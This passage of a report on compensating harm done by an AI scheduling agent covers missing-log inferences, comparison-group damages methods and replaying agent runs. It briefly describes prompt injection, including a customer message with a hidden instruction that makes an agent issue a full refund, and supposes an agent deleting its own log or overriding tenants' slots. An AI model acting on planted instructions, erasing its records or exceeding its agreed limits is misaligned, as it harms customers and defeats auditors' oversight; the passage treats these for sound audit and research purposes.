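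The hashing technique could still help with baselines if the depot company applied it to more than the agent's actions. The company could give the tenants a signed hash of the full slot table every evening, before any dispute. An auditor could later confirm that the table had not changed since that evening, but not that it was accurate to begin with.

### When records are missing

Courts have long drawn adverse inferences, which are conclusions against the party responsible for missing evidence. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1721), a chimney sweep's boy sued a jeweller for a jewel the boy had found. The jeweller did not produce it, so the court told the jury to presume that it was of the finest quality.

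US federal courts draw such inferences less readily from electronic records. Under a rule in force since December 2015, a court may presume that lost data was unfavourable only if the party that lost it intended to deprive the other side of it. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, reports that several appeals courts had previously required only negligence. Courts can still order milder measures to repair the harm the loss caused the other side. But the rule provides no remedy if another source can replace the data, or if the data disappeared before anyone could reasonably foresee a lawsuit. An injured party should therefore make a written request for records as soon as it disputes an offer.

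The intent requirement is hard to apply when an agent deletes its own log, because the agent is not a party to the case and its operator may have intended nothing. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that missing or selective logs should justify an adverse inference or shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging. A US federal court would still require intent before drawing an adverse inference from lost electronic records. Yao also suggests that courts treat poor logging as evidence of a defective design, which may be more useful in federal court, especially where no log was lost because the agent never made one.

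Verifiable agent insurance avoids the question of intent because the provider agrees in advance to lose if the log is missing, even after an innocent computer crash. That seems fair for a small fixed payout, since the provider is in the best position to keep backups. For an open-ended loss, the inference should be limited to what the missing record would have shown. If the slot history for the four late weeks disappeared, the accountant could reasonably presume that the agent had delayed the bakery's deliveries throughout, but could not infer from the gap that the bakery had been earning £7,000 a week.

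The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Zabihi v Janzemini & Ors* (2009) shows how a trial judge can set a figure when neither side is reliable. Zabihi had given Janzemini four sets of jewellery to sell. Janzemini first told Zabihi they had been stolen, then produced other jewellery worth about £30,000 and said it was Zabihi's. Zabihi claimed £2 million, relying on a letter that the judge found he had fabricated.

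The trial judge declined to presume the highest value, because nobody could establish what the missing jewellery was like. But he also rejected the argument that Zabihi should therefore receive almost nothing. He started from the prices the two men had in mind before the lawsuit, roughly £340,000 to £500,000, and allowed for the large gap between retail and open-market prices. He settled on £125,000, the midpoint of his estimated range. An auditor could likewise give more weight to what each side wrote before it knew a claim would follow.

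### The injured party's books and other people's privacy

The bakery also has a reason to misstate its records. It could move income into the weeks before the departure point or leave out sales during the weeks of harm. Omitting £300 of cash sales a week for the eight weeks after the move would add £2,400 to its claim.

The accountant can check recorded sales against flour invoices and electricity meter readings, since the bakery can't make more bread without more of both. If recorded sales fall while flour use stays the same, some sales may be missing. But the bakery may also have baked as usual and thrown away bread that arrived too late to sell, so the accountant should ask about waste before suspecting fraud. Tax returns from before the dispute also help, because a business has little reason to overstate its profit to the tax authority.

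Collecting all this evidence exposes people who have no part in the dispute. Hua and colleagues post only hashes of the logs to the public ledger because the logs may contain private data. But someone can still work out a single figure from its hash. For example, they could look for a tenant's weekly sales by hashing every whole number up to 50,000 and checking for a match. Appending a long, secret random number to the figure before hashing it prevents this.

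The verifier still sees the full log. Hua and colleagues suggest that a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a check passed without revealing the data, could replace a trusted verifier. That might work for a yes-or-no rule, but an accountant judging whether two bakeries are comparable needs to see their figures. The accountant can ask for weekly totals instead of individual purchases.

The bakery's accountant tells the depot company to stop deleting records and to keep its backups, though these may not be enough to rerun the agent faithfully. The agent's log is missing two days from the first week of late departures. A separate company runs the trackers on the bakery's vans, and the agent could not edit their data. The trackers show departures at 5:40 on both days. The accountant uses them to fill the gap and does not treat the missing days as evidence against the depot company. Bank and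 card-payment records match the bakery's books to within £40 a week, and several other tenants agree to let their card-payment companies send the accountant weekly sales totals.

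## Estimating the but-for outcome from comparison data

The accountant now knows what the agent did and what the bakery earned, but still needs to estimate the bakery's but-for profit for each of the claim's 12 weeks. Damages experts estimate this from weeks or businesses that the harmful action did not affect. They can use the injured party's own past results, the results of similar firms, or both, as the Paris Court of Appeal explains in *Which economic methods should be used to assess damage* (2024).

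In the formulas below, $Y_0$ is the bakery's average weekly profit in the eight clean weeks before the departure point. $C_0$ is the average profit of the comparison businesses in the same weeks, and $C_t$ is their average in a later week $t$. As before, $B_t$ is what the bakery would have earned in week $t$, and each method estimates it differently.

### Lost sales and lost profit

Some of the accountant's records, such as card-payment totals, show only sales, so the accountant has to subtract avoided costs, which are the costs the bakery would have incurred to make the lost sales. In an example from Allen and colleagues, a manufacturer says that a rival's disparagement cost it $10 million in sales. It subtracts the $4 million in production costs and $200,000 in commissions that it avoided, leaving a claim of $5.8 million.

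Suppose the bakery's sales were £3,000 a week lower after the move than in the clean weeks, and it saved £1,000 a week on flour, packaging and overtime. Its weekly profit then fell by £2,000, from £6,000 to £4,000. Its rent and most of its wages stayed the same, because a business can cut few of these costs within eight weeks. Over two years it could cut more of them, so the same fall in sales would reduce its profit by less.

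Experts also have to avoid counting a loss twice. Allen and colleagues describe a marketing company that failed because a manufacturer supplied defective products. The company claims both its set-up costs and the profits it would have made with sound products. But it could not have earned those profits without paying the set-up costs, so it can't recover both. The bakery would make a similar mistake if it had paid a courier £150 a week to rescue early orders and claimed that cost on top of its lost profit, because the £4,000 is what remained after it had paid the courier.

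### The bakery's own past

The before-and-after method assumes that profit would have stayed at its earlier level:

$$B_t = Y_0.$$

The before-and-after method needs only the injured party's books. For the bakery, it gives a but-for figure of £6,000 a week, the same as before the move, and so a loss of £16,000 over the eight weeks after the move.

The method works only if nothing else that affects profit would have changed. An agent can break this assumption by disturbing the reference period, which is why the accountant left out the weeks of late departures. The assumption can also fail without interference. A bakery that sells more bread in winter would appear to have been harmed every spring, and eight clean weeks are too few to show whether this bakery's sales are seasonal.

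### Similar businesses

The yardstick method uses what similar, unaffected businesses earned in the same weeks. The accountant excludes the tenant that received the bakery's 5:00 slots, since it may have gained from them. Four bakeries agree to share their accounts. Two are tenants at the depot and had almost no change to their slots, and two use another company's depot. In the clean weeks they earned between £4,400 and £5,600 a week, averaging £5,000. The average was still £5,000 during the four weeks of late departures, then fell to £4,750 in the eight weeks after the move.

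The simplest yardstick sets $B_t = C_t$. The bakery's baseline after the move would then be £4,750 and its loss only £6,000. That is too low, because the bakery earned £1,000 a week more than the others before the agent changed anything. An expert can correct for size by using

$$B_t = r_t S,$$

where $r_t$ is the comparison businesses' profit per unit of size and $S$ is the size of the injured business before the harm.

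The choice of ratio can greatly change the result. In another example from Allen and colleagues, an oil company breaks an agreement by opening a gas station near an existing one, which then sells 700,000 fewer gallons a year. Stations nearby have sold for an average of $0.26 per gallon of yearly sales, so the oil company's expert puts the loss at $182,000. The operator's expert finds that each lost gallon lowers the station's value by $0.47, or $329,000 in total. Rent and other fixed costs stay the same when sales fall, so each lost gallon reduces the station's value by more than the average value per gallon. Allen and colleagues consider the operator's approach conceptually correct. An accountant who multiplied the bakery's lost loaves by its average profit per loaf would understate its loss for the same reason.

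A yardstick comparison assumes that the businesses differ only in ways the expert has adjusted for. An agent that manages all of them can make that assumption false. If the depot's agent had always given its early slots to restaurants and its late ones to bakeries, the other bakeries would be poor yardsticks even though nobody had moved their slots.

### Comparing changes

Difference-in-differences uses only the change in the comparison group's profit:

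$$B_t = Y_0 + (C_t - C_0).$$

The comparison method needs figures for both the injured party and the comparison group, from before and after the departure point. In the four weeks of late departures, the comparison bakeries' profit did not change, so the baseline remains £6,000. Slack trade is therefore unlikely to explain the bakery's fall in profit that month. The bakery could still have lost a customer for reasons of its own, which no comparison group would reveal, so the accountant also has to read its order book.

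After the move, the comparison bakeries earned £250 a week less than before. The bakery's baseline becomes £5,750 and its loss £14,000.

This calculation rests on the parallel trends assumption, which is that without the harmful action both groups' average profit would have changed by the same amount. But the comparison bakeries' fall of £250 was also a fall of 5%. If the bakery would have suffered the same percentage fall, the formula is

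$$B_t = Y_0 \times \frac{C_t}{C_0} = £6{,}000 \times \frac{£4{,}750}{£5{,}000} = £5{,}700,$$

and the loss is £13,600. The baseline in pounds exceeds the proportional one by

$$(Y_0 - C_0)\,\frac{C_0 - C_t}{C_0} = £1{,}000 \times 5\% = £50 \text{ a week}.$$

The two baselines are equal if both groups start at the same level or if the comparison group's profit doesn't change. More generally, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) prove in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that the parallel trends assumption holds in every unit of measurement essentially only in three cases: who was affected was effectively random, the distribution of outcomes without the action was stable over time, or the population is a mixture of a group that fits the first case and a group that fits the second. The depot's agent did not choose the bakery at random, and trade changed after the move, so the accountant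 has to justify the choice between pounds and percentages.

A proportional adjustment suits a fall in demand that reduces every bakery's profit by the same percentage, which could happen if people bought less bread everywhere and the bakeries had similar cost structures. An adjustment in pounds suits a new cost of the same size for everyone, such as a flat weekly charge of £250. The comparison bakeries' profits may help to decide between the two. With a 5% fall, the bakery that earned £5,600 would lose £280 a week and the one that earned £4,400 would lose £220, while with a flat charge each would lose £250. But a small bakery's profit can easily vary by more than £30 from week to week, so eight weeks of profits probably won't show which adjustment is right. Invoices are more useful, because a new charge would appear on all of them.

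An agent can also break the parallel trends assumption through its choice of whom to harm. Suppose it moved the bakery because it had correctly predicted that the bakery's orders would fall. The bakery's profit would then have fallen relative to the other bakeries' even without the move, so the baseline would be too high. If the agent had taken the slots from a business that was about to grow, the baseline would be too low. The accountant therefore needs to know why the agent picked this bakery, as well as why it changed any slots at all.

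### Forecasts from other data

An expert can also use regression, a statistical method that estimates how profit moves with other things, such as the weather or the number of people in the street. The expert fits the model to the period before the harm, then puts in the later values to forecast profit:

$$B_t = \hat\beta_0 + \hat\beta_1 x_{1t} + \dots + \hat\beta_k x_{kt}.$$

Here the $x$ values are the predictors in week $t$, and the $\hat\beta$ values are the relationships the expert estimated from the earlier weeks. The method needs a long enough record to estimate each relationship. The bakery's eight clean weeks might support one predictor, or two at most.

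Regression can help with the dispute between the estate agent, whose expert extended past growth, and the broker, whose expert relied on the later fall in the property market. Suppose the estate agent earned $80,000 a year, with growth of 10% a year, and the market then fell by 20%. Extending the growth gives $88,000 for the next year. If earnings follow the market one for one, the figure is $64,000, and if they follow it half as strongly, it is $72,000. Allen and colleagues point out that the broker has to show a relationship between market conditions and estate agents' earnings. Showing that the market fell is not enough. Data on other estate agents' earnings in earlier booms and slumps could show how strong the relationship is.

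A forecast is inaccurate if it leaves out an important factor. Allen and colleagues imagine manufacturers who form a cartel just after two of them have merged. If the merger raised prices, someone forecasting only from earlier data would attribute the whole increase to the cartel.

A forecast also goes wrong if the harmful action changed one of the predictors. A cartel that buys much of the world's supply of some input affects the input's price, so a forecast that uses the actual price includes part of the cartel's effect. The direction of the error is easy to get wrong. Allen and colleagues expect the input to cost less without the cartel in their main text, but say in a footnote that it would cost more. The footnote seems right, because a cartel restricts its output and so buys less of the input.

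At the depot, this mistake could reduce the claim to zero. Suppose the bakery's weekly profit is £1,000 plus £50 for every café order. It had 100 orders a week in the clean weeks, for a profit of £6,000, and 60 after the move, for a profit of £4,000. The orders fell because the bread arrived late, but a forecast that uses the actual number of orders would match the bakery's actual profit and show no loss. The accountant should use only predictors that the agent could not influence, such as the weather, school holidays and national flour prices.

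### Synthetic control

The forest researchers' synthetic controls were weighted mixes of other properties. For a business, the formula is

$$B_t = \sum_j w_j C_{jt}, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1,$$

where $C_{jt}$ is the profit of comparison business $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. The expert chooses the weights so that the mix follows the injured business as closely as possible before the harm, and assumes that it would have continued to do so. The method therefore needs a fairly long record for every business. Economists first used it to estimate what terrorism had cost the economy of the Basque Country. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) reviews 31 applications and finds that small data sets are very common.

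The bakery earned £6,000 a week in the clean weeks, while the most profitable of the four comparison bakeries earned £5,600. No mix of the four can reach £6,000, and even the most profitable one alone would set the baseline about £400 a week too low. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) simulates cases in which the affected unit lies outside the range of all its comparators. It first subtracts each unit's average, so the mix has to match changes in the affected unit instead of its level. It also sets aside part of the earlier period for validation. The accountant could choose the weights using four of the clean weeks and check them on the other four, though so few weeks would make a weak test.

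The results can also depend on choices that look like technical details. When a predictor consists of categories, such as the shares of workers in different industries, the analyst has to leave one category out. In simulations, *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) found that the estimates varied substantially with this choice in every version of the method it used. They varied most under the default settings of Stata, a common statistics program. An expert should therefore make these choices before seeing the results.

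Unequal weights make the method easier to influence. If one comparison bakery has 60% of the weight, an agent that causes it to lose £500 a week lowers the weekly baseline by £300. If four bakeries were weighted equally, the same loss would lower it by only £125.

### When the harm spreads to the comparison group

Every method that uses other businesses assumes that the harmful action did not affect them. Suppose it changed the comparison bakeries' average profit by $s_t$. The difference-in-differences estimate in pounds then becomes

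$$B_t + s_t,$$

so it is wrong by the full amount of the spillover. The proportional estimate magnifies the error by $Y_0/C_0$, which is 1.2 for the bakery.

Cafés that could not get early bread from the bakery may have bought it from the other four. If each of the four gained £200 a week this way, the baseline in pounds would be £200 a week too high, and the depot company would overpay by £1,600 over the eight weeks. If the agent had instead cost each of them £200 a week, for example by crowding their loading bays with vans it had rerouted, the bakery would receive £1,600 too little.

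The accountant first compares the two bakeries at the depot with the two that use another company's depot. Average profit fell by about £250 in both pairs, so the agent probably didn't harm the depot's other tenants. This check can't rule out that customers moved from the bakery to these four, which could have helped all of them. The accountant looks through the four bakeries' accounts for cafés that left the bakery and finds none.

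| Method | Baseline after the move | Loss in the 8 weeks after the move | Loss over all 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's claim | £4,500 | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| Yardstick without adjustment | £4,750 | £6,000 | £8,000 |
| Difference-in-differences, proportional | £5,700 | £13,600 | £19,600 |
| Difference-in-differences, in pounds | £5,750 | £14,000 | £20,000 |
| Before-and-after | £6,000 | £16,000 | £22,000 |

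The accountant rejects the plain yardstick because it ignores the bakery's higher profit in the clean weeks, and the before-and-after figure because it ignores the later fall in trade. That leaves £19,600 and £20,000, provided that the late departures caused all of the earlier fall in profit. The small £400 gap makes the result look more certain than it is, because both figures rely on the same four bakeries.

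### Tests against randomised experiments

Researchers can test these methods against a randomised experiment that has already measured an effect. They replace the experiment's control group with a comparison group from other data and see how much the estimate changes.

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested estimates from comparison data against an experiment, using a US job training programme for people who had great difficulty finding work. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, describe the test and repeat it with modern methods. In the experiment, training raised men's yearly earnings by about $886. When LaLonde used comparison groups from national surveys instead, his estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative. The groups were a poor match because the men in them had earned an average of about $14,000 or $19,000 in 1975, depending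 on the survey, compared with $3,000 for the men in the experiment.

Imbens and Xu found that various modern methods gave similar estimates once they restricted the data to people who resembled each other. They then ran placebo tests, applying the methods to earnings from before the training, when its true effect was zero. The methods generally failed these tests, so the groups probably still differed in ways the data did not capture. Several methods can therefore agree and all be wrong if they use the same comparison group, as the accountant's two estimates do.

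Better data can improve the results considerably. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, used US tax records to estimate the effects of 24 training and employment programmes that 37 randomised trials had already measured. Their model learned from people who had not taken part how later earnings depend on five years of work history, industry, family and neighbourhood. It then forecast what each participant would have earned without the programme. The estimated effect is essentially the average gap

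$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(A_i - \hat{m}(X_i)\big),$$

where $A_i$ is what participant $i$ earned and $\hat{m}(X_i)$ is the forecast from that person's earlier characteristics. A further correction for the model's errors on similar non-participants made little difference.

The estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the trial results. For one programme, Year Up United, the model put the gain in yearly earnings at $10,116, and the trial put it at $9,627. The typical error across all the programmes was $2,073, slightly less than the trials' own $2,126. This error has two parts:

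$$\sqrt{1{,}717^2 + 1{,}162^2} \approx 2{,}073.$$

The $1,717 is bias, the error that would remain however many participants the data covered, and the $1,162 is chance variation. The trials have no such bias but more chance variation, because they are smaller. The methods researchers had used on LaLonde's data did much worse, with typical biases of $3,960 and $4,485, and larger samples alone hardly improved them. The gains came from combining long work histories with a flexible model.

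This is strong evidence that comparison data can sometimes stand in for an experiment, but the bakery's accountant has far less to work with. Chetty and colleagues had records on 327 million people and estimated averages for groups, in which individual surprises largely cancel out. The accountant has four bakeries and wants the loss of a single firm. Chetty and colleagues also recommend their approach only for programmes similar to those they tested. (Chetty leads an organisation that builds on these methods to invest in training programmes.)

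Their failures are relevant to AI agents too. The model overpredicted earnings in the year people enrolled, because many adults had joined after a setback, such as losing a job, that nobody could have predicted from their earlier records. Chetty and colleagues also cite work by Gordon and others, who found large biases when they tested similar methods on Facebook advertising. Facebook had targeted the advertisements using bidding data that the researchers did not have. With that data, they could probably have removed the bias. An agent may likewise choose whom to affect using information that is not in anyone's records, so an auditor has good reason to ask for the data behind the agent's choice before trusting any comparison group.

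Results from other fields are mixed.

- **Schools and social policy.** *Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* combined 12 tests of a method that measures how far two groups depart from their earlier trends. The average bias was between −0.01 and 0.042 standard deviations. Sims, Anders and Zieger repeated four school trials with the same method and found a bias of 0.03 standard deviations at school level.
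- **Electricity.** Prest, Wichman and Palmer, in *RCTs Against the Machine*, forecast how much power households would have used without higher prices at peak times. Their forecasts reproduced the results of a randomised experiment, even when they used data only from households that had faced the higher prices.
- **Development programmes.** Bernard, Bryan and colleagues (2023), in *How Biased are Observational Methods in Practice?*, found that the bias averaged zero across many trials but varied widely from one to another. In later work on 44 trials, *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?*, the team calculated that even a study of unlimited size could reliably detect only effects of more than 0.3 standard deviations.

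The development results are the most relevant to the bakery because, with only one claim, the spread of the bias matters more than its average. If weekly profits at similar bakeries had a standard deviation of £1,000, an error of 0.3 standard deviations would be £300 a week. The bakery's estimated loss after the move is about £1,700 a week, so such an error would change the payment but not eliminate the loss.

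No single method is best in every setting. *Triply Robust Panel Estimators* (2025) compared difference-in-differences, synthetic control and several newer methods on simulated data that closely resembled real data sets, and their accuracy varied substantially across settings. The paper recommends that researchers run such simulations on data like their own before choosing a method. A body that handled many delivery claims could do this, but the work would be hard to justify for one bakery.

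### When no unaffected business is left

An agent that serves many businesses can affect all of them at once. Suppose the depot company's agent ran every depot in the city and delayed all the bakeries by the same amount. Their profits would fall together, and difference-in-differences would show almost no loss for any of them.

Prices can mislead in a similar way. Allen and colleagues describe a defendant whose negligence destroys a cargo of wheat worth $17 million. If the cargo was large enough that its loss raised the price of wheat, an expert who values the cargo at the new price will overstate the damages.

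The best remedy is a comparison group from a separate market. For a regional cartel, Allen and colleagues suggest using a region where its members don't operate. The accountant could look for bakeries in another city whose depots use different software. Trade may move differently there, so the accountant would want a longer record to check that the bakeries' trade in the two cities had risen and fallen together before the harm.

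If no such city exists, the accountant can forecast profit from the bakery's own history and from predictors the agent can't influence. The electricity experiment gives this some support, because forecasts using only data from the affected households recovered the true effect. However, household electricity use follows the weather closely, and a small bakery's profit is probably harder to predict.

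The accountant could also compare businesses that the agent harmed to different degrees. Suppose bakeries with a 40-minute delay lost £1,500 a week and those with a 10-minute delay lost £450. The extra 30 minutes cost £1,050, or £35 a minute. At that rate, the 40-minute delay cost £1,400, and the remaining £100 reflects a general fall in trade. This assumes every minute costs the same, which would be wrong if most cafés opened half an hour after the usual delivery. It also assumes customers did not switch from the later bakeries to the earlier ones.

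As a last resort, an expert can use a model of supply and demand to simulate the market without the harm. Such models need a lot of data and many assumptions about how buyers and sellers behave, and Allen and colleagues report frequent disputes over both. The model also has to remove the harm from everyone, not just the claimant. In one of their examples, a company unlawfully keeps rival makers of printer ink cartridges out of the market. A rival claiming damages can't assume that it alone would have entered and sold at the prices the company actually charged, because other sellers would have entered too and prices would have fallen. Similarly, a bakery can't claim the profit it would have made if its own bread had arrived on time while every other bakery's was still late. If every bakery did this, their claims would add up to more than their combined loss.

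## Rerunning the agent's environment without the action

An auditor can't tell from other bakeries' figures whether the depot's agent would have kept this bakery's vans leaving at 5:00 for all 12 weeks. In most damages cases, an expert could only argue about such a question, because nobody can return a company to an earlier date and let its managers decide again. With software, an auditor can sometimes do this by replay, which means restoring a saved state of the agent and its environment, changing what the agent did, and letting the agent continue from there, hundreds of times if necessary.

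Several groups tested replay on AI agents in 2026 to learn why agents fail at tasks, but none calculated compensation. The closest work to that is Chen's insurance design, which prices the gap between an action and its safe default. Chen would accept estimates of that gap from a simulator, a causal model of the environment or logged data.

### The procedure

1. Restore the state from just before the departure point, including the agent's instructions and memory, the databases, the clock and the position of any random-number generator.
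2. Connect the agent to copies of outside services, so that the rerun sends no real emails and makes no real payments.
3. Run forward with nothing changed and compare the result with the records. If they differ, find out why before going on.
4. Replace the harmful action with the agreed substitute conduct and let the same model continue with the same settings.
5. Repeat this many times, because the model may choose differently each time.
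6. Run it equally often with the original action in place.

If $Y_j(a')$ is the outcome of the $j$th rerun with the substitute $a'$, and $Y_j(a)$ is the outcome of the $j$th rerun with the original action $a$, the estimated effect is the difference between the two means:

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} Y_j(a') - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} Y_j(a).$$

Rerunning the original action, even though the records already show what happened, cancels errors that affect both sets of reruns, but not errors that affect only one. For example, if the restored depot sends every van out five minutes too early, each set's mean is five minutes off, but the difference between the means is correct, and the auditor can add it to the real departure time.

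Replacing a single action is often not enough. An agent that gave away the bakery's slot on Monday to save fuel may do the same on Tuesday, and the rerun would then contain nearly all of the harm. The bakery's substitute conduct is a standing rule that the agent leaves the 5:00 slots alone unless the bakery consents, so the accountant has to enforce it on every day of the rerun.

### Placebo reruns of the original action

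*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used this kind of comparison to test how well AI models diagnose other agents' mistakes. Canale and Soulis simulated an online shop's back office, where agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. They collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed and usually failed again on a fresh attempt. A second model read each run and named one step and one action to replace it.

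The system then re-executed the recorded actions up to that step, checking that every response matched the recording exactly. It replaced the action and let the original agent continue five times. As a placebo, it also ran five continuations with the agent's original action at the same step.

The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). None of the differences between the models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The placebo results are more useful to an auditor. When Canale and Soulis restarted the failed runs at a random step and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, they would have credited all of these recoveries to a diagnosis. An auditor who made the same mistake in a compensation case would blame the harmful action for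 losses that varied by chance from run to run.

One refund task shows how much the outcome can depend on the exact substitute. Seven models replaced the email at step 43, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and none of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund.

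Five reruns of each kind are also far too few for one claim. If each continuation has an even chance of success, the difference between two sets of five has a standard error of about 32 percentage points. A benchmark can average out this error over 62 failures, but an auditor with one case needs more reruns. With 500 of each kind, the standard error falls to about 3 points.

Averages can also hide harm. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) compares agent runs that continue from the same state with and without a recovery attempt. According to the paper, the average effect equals the share of runs that the attempt rescues minus the share that it ruins. In 100 runs, ten rescued and none ruined gives the same average as 40 rescued and 30 ruined. If the depot's agent helped some tenants and hurt others, its average effect could be zero even though several tenants had good claims.

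### Why reading the transcript is not enough

A person or a model can read the transcript of an agent's failure and name the cause, which takes less work than rerunning the agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that this can't distinguish a cause from something that merely occurs alongside the failure. They want anyone who blames a failure on part of an agent's history to restore the state, change only that part, and continue the run from there. They would also accept a method that takes less work if it has been validated against such reruns.

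Their own data on attacks against agents show the problem. The benchmark's designers had put the malicious content in responses from online services in 84.6% of the tasks. Those responses carried it in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but that share alone doesn't show that they are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, it remained unclear whether this route was more dangerous than local files.

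In ReplayRCA, Canale and Soulis also ranked the models by how often they picked the step that most other models picked. GPT-6 Astra came first on that measure but eighth at repairing the runs, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.43. Agreement among readers is therefore weak evidence that they have found the action that mattered.

If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, correcting either step may fix the outcome. The reruns don't show which step was wrong, so an auditor still needs the contract or the law to decide what to replace.

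### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) offers a more general way to find causes within a run. It treats the run as a causal model, in which each action depends on chance and on what the agent had seen, and each tool's response depends on the action. At any step, the software can redraw the action, force a particular action, replace a tool's response, edit the history, or switch to another model. It then runs the agent forward from that step repeatedly and reports the effect of the change with a confidence interval.

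In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, pays, and writes a polite confirmation. The payment is the harmful act, but the agent decided on it one step earlier.

Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah addresses this by looking for the last step where redrawing the decision still changes the outcome by a statistically clear amount, after which the agent is committed.

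A failure can also depend on two steps together. Correcting either one then prevents it, so each appears fully responsible and their separate effects add up to about twice the harm. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be corrected. The bakery has the reverse problem, because removing only the move or only the late departures understates the loss. On the earlier before-and-after figures, removing the move saves £4,000 if the late departures remain and £16,000 if they are removed too, an average of £10,000. The same calculation gives £12,000 for the late departures, and the two averages add up to the full £22,000. The bakery doesn't need this split because the depot company owes for both acts, but it could be useful if two operators' agents had each done one of them.

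Shah tested the method only on small artificial models with known answers. In one model, where two steps jointly caused the failure, the method attributed 0.44 and 0.45 of the effect to those steps and almost none to an irrelevant third step, which is close to the correct answer. The demonstrations used imitation tools, and Shah does not cover real tools with side effects.

### How faithfully a run can be restored

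An environment restored from a saved state can diverge from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed script made the agent's choices, so no model could add variation. They restored each state five times, and the copies always matched one another. But they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

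The saved state was missing only the position of the random-number generator. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 runs matched the original. An auditor therefore has to validate a replay by comparing copies with records of what happened, rather than with each other. The final task result never changed in this experiment, so a check of final results alone would have missed the problem. For the bakery, checking only the number of deliveries could likewise miss a change in when they left.

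In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) tried to restore 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. They reran the recorded code without using a model to make new decisions. Their strict standard required the same printed output, database changes and test results as the original run.

| Standard | Runs matched with the declared settings | Runs matched with the random-number generator reset before each step |
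|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test results only | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the failures under the strict standard came from differences in the text stating when a login expired. Those differences may be harmless for recorded code, but a live agent reads that text and could react to it. Complicated runs were the hardest to restore. None of the 20 runs that used several apps met the strict standard with the declared settings, but 18 did with the resets.

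Even the strict standard missed a difference between two restored copies of one run. Both passed every check, but when the researchers logged out and reused an old login token, one copy accepted it and gained a new row in its playlist data, while the other rejected it and gained none. The copies had stored different login details, which none of the checks covered. An auditor should therefore check the parts of the state that the rest of the rerun will use. At the depot, these are the slot table, the van list and the agent's permissions.

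Hosted models, which run on the provider's computers, add further variation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to one such model, and none of four comparable pairs of answers matched, while all 34 repeated calls matched on a system they controlled. If exact repetition is impossible, an auditor can compare averages over many reruns. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of agents playing social games, reran each saved game unchanged on a hosted model to measure how much the results varied. Its reruns also reused the model's recorded answers up to the point of the change, which removed some of the noise.

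Chen avoids the problem by recording an agent's proposals once and replaying that recording through different insurance contracts. The contract software must give identical results every time, so it takes its random seeds from the action and the state and never reads the computer's clock. This works for comparing contracts, but in a compensation case the agent must be free to respond to the changed world, so replaying a recording isn't enough.

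More reruns don't help if the restored agent differs systematically from the original. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a paper on training coding agents with reruns, warns that averaging generally can't remove such a shift. For example, if a provider has replaced the old model with one that respects agreements more carefully, a thousand reruns will give a precise estimate of the new model's behavior instead of the old one's. An operator that wants its agent to be replayable should probably use a model version it can keep. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) ranks replay above other evidence of what a step contributed, but notes that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services limit it.

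### Simulators that the operator built

When nobody can restore the original environment, an operator may offer a simulator instead. For example, in January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who had run out from behind an SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that the company's peer-reviewed model estimates a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. According to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), police did not report any injuries, and the federal road safety agency opened an investigation.

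If 14 mph is the baseline, the robotaxi reduced the harm, and a but-for calculation would result in no compensation. But the model puts the human driver in the same situation as the car, and peer review of the model doesn't settle whether the comparison should start there. Someone who thinks a careful driver would already have slowed down beside a school would start it earlier and might find no collision.

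A simulator can also be accurate on average but inaccurate for a particular accident. In a study that simulated its software in reconstructed crashes, Waymo acknowledged methodological problems in simulating single cases from police reports alone. An auditor who receives only the simulator's output can't tell how much it depends on the assumptions used to reconstruct the accident, so the operator should provide a version that the auditor can run with other starting points and inputs.

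### Joining replay to comparison data

No auditor can restore the bakery's customers to an earlier state. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) notes that a rerun of a system with physical parts normally starts from a digital description of what someone observed, and that a rerun doesn't by itself prove causation. At the depot, the software part ends when the vans leave, so the accountant needs other evidence for what happened afterwards.

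New Zealand's electricity regulator, the Electricity Authority, has combined a rerun with a judgement about people's behaviour to move real money, though no AI agent was involved. It found that South Island hydroelectric generators had disrupted the market from 3 to 27 December 2019 through the prices they offered and the water they let past without generating power. Its *Proposed actions to correct UTS 2019* set out a plan to replace the offers of nine power stations with ones that reflected normal competition when water was plentiful, and then recalculate prices with the market's own software.

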